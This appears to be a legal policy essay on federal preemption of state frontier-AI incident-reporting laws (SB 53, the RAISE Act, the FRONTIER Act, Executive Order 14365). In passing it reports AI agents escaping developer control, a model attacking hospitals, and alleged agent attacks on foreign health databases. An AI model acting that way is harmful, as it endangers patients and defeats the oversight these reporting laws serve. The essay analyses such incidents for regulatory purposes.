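For example, if a released model attacks hospitals, California could argue that its incident reporting duty is not preempted because it concerns events after deployment. That argument wouldn't work for a model that escapes during training. California might therefore still be able to require reports about released models but not about unreleased ones, which are harder for a foreign government to learn about otherwise.

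Preemption would probably do the most damage to internal-use summaries. The draft requires CAISI to set up a confidential way for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their own use of models, but it doesn't clearly require developers to use it. If the draft preempted the state summaries, they might not regularly reach any government. However, federally licensed auditors would report to CAISI every six months, which could fill part of the gap.

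Preemption would begin when the President signed the bill, but CAISI would have up to 180 days to open its reporting system. Until the system opened, a developer might have no federal system to report to and no enforceable duty to report to a state.

Unlike current law, the draft would let any state attorney general opt in to receive copies of the reports that CAISI gets, even if the state has no AI law of its own. It also preserves state laws on "the handling of information received under this Act." New York might use that provision to let its Attorney General share copies with other governments, much as DFS may share reports now, so a foreign government could receive a federal report from a state.

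Both the reporting duty and the preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The state laws would then presumably become enforceable again, if the states hadn't repealed them.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte's office, in its announcement of the bill, describes it as a national framework based on risk. It differs from the June draft in ways that matter here:

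| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal recipient | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Deception by a model | Not listed | Listed, in nearly the same words as SB 53 |
| Internal-use summaries | A way to report, but no clear duty | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
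| Copies for state attorneys general | Yes, if they opt in | Yes, if they opt in |
| Express power to send reports abroad | None | None |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

The FRONTIER Act would collect better information and collect it sooner, but it has the same weakness in handling urgent incidents. It would still send the 24-hour report to a law enforcement agency and exempt these incidents from the 72-hour rule. It would also keep access restricted to people with a need to know.

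The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. A published order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity," so a French official might learn more from it than from an anonymized annual report. But the first order in any emergency would be provisional, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders.

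The preemption clause expressly covers incident reporting, where states could not adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers. The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California would argue that SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so its duties aren't new. Developers would answer that "new" covers any obligation beyond those in the federal act, and that a national framework would make little sense if the three main state laws survived it. The developers' reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but the sponsors could easily have made the clause clearer.

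The bill also lacks the June draft's protection for state laws on handling federal reports. An attorney general could still receive copies, but the Under Secretary could write the procedures for sending them and might set conditions on sharing. RAISE's transmission clause wouldn't apply to these copies, because it covers documents that developers send to DFS under New York law. But the preemption clause restricts what states may require of developers and doesn't address what state agencies do with reports they already hold, so DFS could still send an old report to France on the same terms as before.

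### Reception and prospects

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but found opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Trahan had expected trouble because, as Roll Call noted, she had already received significant pushback on the idea of a three-year preemption.

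Splitting off the safety provisions gave opponents less to attack, but the bill didn't move quickly. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed it as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. By early December Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law preempting state AI laws. Bills die when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act in January 2027 unless it passes in the last weeks of the year.

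The Democratic victories in the midterms make a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety rules attached very unlikely. Democrats will choose which bills get hearings and votes, and most of them opposed preemption even when it came with such rules. But Senate Republicans can block most bills, and Trump can veto a law that adds federal duties while leaving the state ones in place. Preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to demand in return for those duties. Any frontier safety law passed in the next two years will therefore probably replace at least some state reporting requirements, so the details of the replacement are worth debating now.

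### One incident under three kinds of federal law

Suppose the model attacks the hospitals in Oakland, Montreal and Lyon a year after Congress has acted. Congress could have passed a bare moratorium like the 2025 House text, a law that replaces state reporting, or a law that sets a federal minimum and lets states ask for more. Federal health privacy rules work the last way, leaving stricter state laws in force. The table uses the FRONTIER Act as the law that replaces state reporting, assuming that it overrides the existing state laws and that developers must report urgent incidents to the Commerce Department as well as to the police.

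| Federal law | Which government must get a report? | Can the report go abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare moratorium | None, under an AI law | Only if the developer reports voluntarily to a government that may share it, or tells the foreign government itself |
| Replacement | A law enforcement agency within 24 hours and the Commerce Department within 72; state attorneys general who opted in get copies | The federal government may share it, subject to trade secret law; a state's power to share its copy is doubtful |
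| Federal minimum | The same federal recipients, plus Cal OES, DFS and the Illinois agencies | The federal government may share it, and New York's law arguably lets DFS do so too |

With the moratorium in place, general privacy laws might still require the Oakland hospital to report a data breach. The hospital could describe what happened to its own computers, but it wouldn't know which model was responsible or whether the developer had regained control. The developer could voluntarily tell CISA or Cal OES, and EU rules might require it to tell the European Commission. Lyon would therefore be somewhat more likely than Montreal to be warned, but both would depend heavily on the developer.

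The replacement law would require a report to the federal government within three days, which is much better than relying on California to forward one after up to 15 days. It would also leave only one government with both the report and clear authority to talk to other countries. If the Under Secretary's office didn't recognize the danger, or the White House wanted to keep the incident quiet, a state attorney general with a copy of the report might be the only other official who knew. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal employees, so it wouldn't stop that attorney general from calling Montreal, but the federal conditions attached to the copy might.

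A federal minimum offers the best chance of a warning because the federal government and New York could each send one. If the federal government sent none, DFS would still have its own report and could claim statutory authority to send a warning, though doing so would be legally risky if the State Department objected. Cal OES could describe the danger in its own words. Developers would object, with some justification, to reporting to several governments while trying to stop an attack. States could reduce that burden by accepting the federal report in place of their own, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act already allow, but California might then no longer receive a report.

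A replacement law could do nearly as well if it included two provisions that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, lacks. The first would require the Commerce Department to send urgent reports to CISA immediately. The second would authorize both agencies to share those reports with the governments of affected countries, which would also supply the legal authorization that the Trade Secrets Act requires.

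## The executive order on state AI laws and its enforcement

On December 11, 2025, days after preemption was dropped from the defense bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, an attempt to get some of the same results through federal agencies. The order does not cancel any state law. A President can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but displacing a state law normally takes a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one. Some news outlets still reported that Trump had blocked state AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) accused them of failing a basic civics test.

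### What the order tells agencies to do

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set short deadlines, and the agencies missed most of them.

| Who | Task | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9; one known court case, in Colorado |
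| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Still missing in late June; apparently not published since |
| Commerce Department | Make the listed states ineligible for leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | No AI condition publicly known |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently not opened |
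| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law overrides state laws on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; apparently not final |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Framework sent in March |

The order's exemptions cover state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI, along with "other topics" to be decided later. Incident reporting isn't on the list. The exemptions limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress, and nothing in the text stops the Justice Department from suing over an exempted law, such as one on child safety.

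### The federal reporting and disclosure standard

The order's one-sentence instruction to the FCC is the part aimed most directly at laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. The order doesn't specify what developers would report, how quickly, or to whom. The FCC could follow the instruction without requiring developers to report incidents, for example by making them publish their test results instead.

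In September 2025, before the order existed, FCC chairman Brendan Carr was already exploring whether the commission could block "heavy handed" state AI rules, though experts were doubtful (Route Fifty, *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, 2025). The day after Trump signed the order, Carr announced that the FCC would open the proceeding (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). But the FCC's deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list, and in June Jung described the commission as "in limbo" while it waited. If the list came out on the last day of 2026, the FCC would have until the end of March 2027 to begin the proceeding. It would then have to propose a rule, take comments, adopt the rule and defend it in court.

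The court case would be the hardest part. Agencies can preempt state law by regulation, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let the FCC override local technical standards for cable television signals because Congress had given it power over that subject. Two years earlier, in another FCC case, the Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power. The Communications Act covers communication by wire and radio, including phone companies, broadcasters, cable systems and satellites. OpenAI isn't a phone company, though it sends its models' answers over those networks.

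One possible basis is section 253 of the act, which lets the FCC set aside state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services. The FCC raised state AI laws in a 2025 inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. State attorneys general replied that the FCC couldn't plausibly claim such power unless it was ready to "regulate the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law" (Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*). They listed state laws on rents set by AI, scams and automated decisions, and argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks (Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organizations made the same objection. EPIC (2026) argues that Congress never gave the FCC jurisdiction to preempt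 state AI rules.

The FCC has lost similar cases about networks themselves. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* describes a 2016 ruling that overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington went further, holding that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it lacks authority to regulate. The FCC had disclaimed the power to impose net neutrality rules on internet providers but still tried to stop states from imposing their own. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its net neutrality law. AI developers are further from the FCC's powers than internet providers are.

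A narrower rule might survive, because section 253 could plausibly apply to a state law that made it harder for a phone company to use AI in running its own network. Such a rule wouldn't help a developer avoid reporting a runaway model to Cal OES.

If a court upheld a broad FCC standard anyway, the standard would displace only "conflicting" state laws, and a company can usually avoid a conflict by filing two reports. To displace state reporting duties, the FCC would therefore have to make its standard a ceiling, by deciding that any further state duty would defeat the federal purpose. Under a ceiling, Cal OES and DFS might stop receiving new incident reports, and DFS would then have nothing new to send to France. The FCC would have reports only if it had chosen to require them. It has experience running such a system, since phone companies already report major network outages to it in confidence.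 But its regular foreign contacts are telecommunications regulators, so a warning for a hospital in Lyon would still have to go through another agency.

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal standard, including guidance, in place of its own, and the administration could use this option to avoid a dispute over the FCC's powers. But the federal standard would have to be about as strict as California's, which is hard to reconcile with the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome" one. The federal guidance on AI incidents from October 2026 is further along than anything at the FCC, but its ten voluntary practices may not be strict enough.

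### The list of onerous laws

The Commerce Department's list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. It must also include laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. That wording could put SB 53 and the RAISE Act on the list even though neither regulates the content of a model's answers.

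The First Amendment argument has some force in California. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report to the Attorney General how they defined and policed hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. An incident report under SB 53 mostly contains facts, such as the date a model escaped, and courts accept compelled statements of fact more readily. Internal-use summaries are more open to challenge because they involve judgments about what might go wrong, but a developer only has to summarize an assessment it has already made, and the summary stays confidential.

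The Commerce Department bases the list on its general power to study and advise on communications policy. The list would bind nobody, and judges would not have to agree with it, but the other parts of the order depend on it.

Some members of Congress have lobbied to get New York's law included. In a letter to the department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, they say the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator" and object to incident reporting among other duties. They also object to mandatory annual audits, though the amended act doesn't require audits by outside auditors. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration has grouped the RAISE Act with Colorado's AI law as "woke" legislation from Democratic states. That description fits Colorado's law, which covers algorithmic discrimination, better than the RAISE Act, which covers risks such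 as stolen model weights.

### Broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The Trump administration later made states redo their plans at lower cost, and about $21 billion was left over. The order directs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the program, to deny this money to states on the list "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

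The Constitution's Spending Clause lets Congress attach conditions to grants. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law withholding 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. In 2012, the Court found it coercive for Congress to threaten states' entire Medicaid funding, which was more than 10% of an average state's budget. California couldn't easily argue that a condition on BEAD money is coercive, because its whole original share was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the state's annual budget.

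California has a stronger argument that the condition didn't come from Congress. Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created BEAD, and a President can't add conditions to a grant without authority from Congress. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump on this ground in 2018, after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The link to broadband is also weak. The order tells NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction, but it's hard to see how filing an incident report with Cal OES would slow the laying of fiber.

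A separate provision requires all agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with a disfavored law might have to sign a binding promise not to enforce it while receiving the money. This might harm the state's law more than a lawsuit would, because developers could ignore SB 53 even though it remained law. But no state is known to have made such a promise about a frontier AI law.

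NTIA has moved slowly on the BEAD money. In March 2026 it postponed guidance on how states could spend it and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had missed, but said more guidance wasn't coming right away (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

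California accepted BEAD funding in November but disputed some of the federal conditions. According to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the dispute concerns net neutrality and the duty of some phone companies to serve every customer in their area. Neither subject is related to SB 53.

### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it argues that an AI company may be deceiving users if it secretly steers a model toward goals they didn't ask for, even to comply with state law. The FTC concedes that its statute doesn't expressly preempt state laws. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues instead that a state law requiring deception would conflict with the federal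 ban on it, and uses Colorado's law as its main example.

This theory has little bearing on incident reports, because telling Cal OES that a model escaped doesn't change the model's answers or deceive anyone who uses it. A policy statement isn't a law, and a court could reject the FTC's reasoning. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, noted in March that none of the agency's AI consumer protection cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits, so the FTC had no settled law on AI to summarize. The International Center for Law & Economics knew of no state AI law that would make it impossible to also obey the FTC Act. The State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, partly because it assumes that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

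### The Colorado lawsuit

The Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General or a designee leads it. The task force has no special legal powers, so it must persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or preempted, like anyone else who sues a state.

Its first success came in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed on April 9, 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act. The act tried to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Jung, Colorado's Attorney General agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. Colorado's legislature then replaced the act with a narrower one.

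This shows that a federal lawsuit can help push a state to retreat, but it set little precedent because the state had agreed to the pause and the legislature acted before any final ruling on the Constitution. Colorado's act also did not concern reporting runaway models. Jung thinks the Justice Department would have a harder time without a private company as plaintiff. A developer that has to file reports can easily show that SB 53 affects it, whereas the federal government would need to identify an interest of its own. Lawsuits can also challenge only one law at a time.

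Nobody appears to have sued to stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The large developers have less reason to challenge SB 53 now that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it and the White House also wants incidents disclosed. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another AI group, this time to coordinate its own enforcement involving AI and to work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

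### Interstate commerce after the pork case

If someone does sue, the complaint will probably invoke the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), courts can also strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

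Challengers could also once argue that a state may not control business beyond its borders, but the Supreme Court greatly weakened that argument in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. It imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in states like Iowa had to pay for bigger pens. All nine justices refused to strike down the law merely because of its effects in other states. They read the older cases as mainly about discrimination, which the pork producers hadn't alleged.

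The producers also lost on balancing, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh pig farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden. Six of the nine justices accepted some form of balancing, so a developer could try to challenge SB 53 on that ground. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, concedes that the ruling narrowed the doctrine but says the doctrine is "far from dormant."

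Courts have since ruled both ways. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected another challenge to the pork law, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2025. Also in 2025, a different federal appeals court kept Minnesota from enforcing a limit on generic drug prices because the law reached sales between companies outside the state. A developer would compare SB 53 to the Minnesota law, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California. On its face, the act could require a Texas company that trained its model in Texas to report deaths in France to California.

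Even so, a challenge to the reporting duties would probably fail. They apply equally to companies from every state, and filling in a short form costs far less than rebuilding a pig farm. A developer can file the form without changing the model it sells elsewhere. A court would weigh that burden against the lives that an early warning might save. It might limit SB 53 to developers that do business in California, but that would still cover the most important ones. A challenge to a state rule on how to train models would be stronger, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state.

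### The case for one national rule

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the policy case for preemption in the legal publication Lawfare in May 2025. They argued that frontier AI is a national matter because the same models serve the whole country, and that a large state's rules can govern companies everywhere. They thought Congress should set the rules for developing models, and they worried that small companies couldn't keep up with hundreds of state bills.

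The point about democratic control is a good one, because a voter in Ohio can't vote out the California legislators whose law shapes the model she uses. But the worry about small companies hardly applies to incident reporting, because only large developers risk penalties for failing to report. The number of bills also exaggerates the problem. States considered more than 1,000 bills in 2025 but enacted 145 AI-related laws, a count that S&P Global takes from the tracking firm MultiState. The three frontier reporting laws cover nearly the same incidents, though their different deadlines can still be a nuisance for a company trying to regain control of a model.

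In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). But many of them oppose an agency blocking state laws when Congress has put nothing in their place. EPIC similarly accuses the FTC of trying to halt laws that legislators passed to protect consumers.

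These replies are convincing against the order, which can remove protections but can't create a complete federal system. They would be much weaker against a federal law that required equally good reports and sent them to an agency able to act on them.

### Pressure on other states

The White House has had more success with Republican legislatures than in court. In February 2026 it told leaders of Utah's Senate that it opposed HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. White House officials called the bill "unfixable," and it didn't pass before the session ended in March. The order's exemption for child safety evidently didn't protect the bill. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis pushed for AI rules and the Senate passed a bill, but House leaders preferred a federal approach and the House didn't take it up in the regular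 session.

Either bill might have failed anyway. But a Republican legislator has more to lose from defying Trump than a Democrat does, and threats of lawsuits and lost grants can deter a cautious legislature even if they would fail in court.

The pressure didn't stop New York or Illinois, which both enacted their reporting laws after the order. By June, states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order may therefore have kept reporting laws out of some Republican states while leaving them intact where most of the large developers are.

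### The reporting duties today

SB 53's reporting duties remain enforceable. No federal statute overrides them, and no court is known to have blocked them. A developer that skipped a report because of the executive order would have no defense if California sued. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, and the order does not delay them.

California can also sue AI companies under general laws, which the order's list of AI laws would be unlikely to include. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute on its first page. Even the main preemption proposals in Congress would mostly leave such laws in place.

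The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 usually doesn't require companies to report a loss of control that causes no death or injury, so California may have learned of most of these incidents only because it investigated. The complaint also lists unauthorized access to or attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information," though its introduction doesn't name the governments. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.
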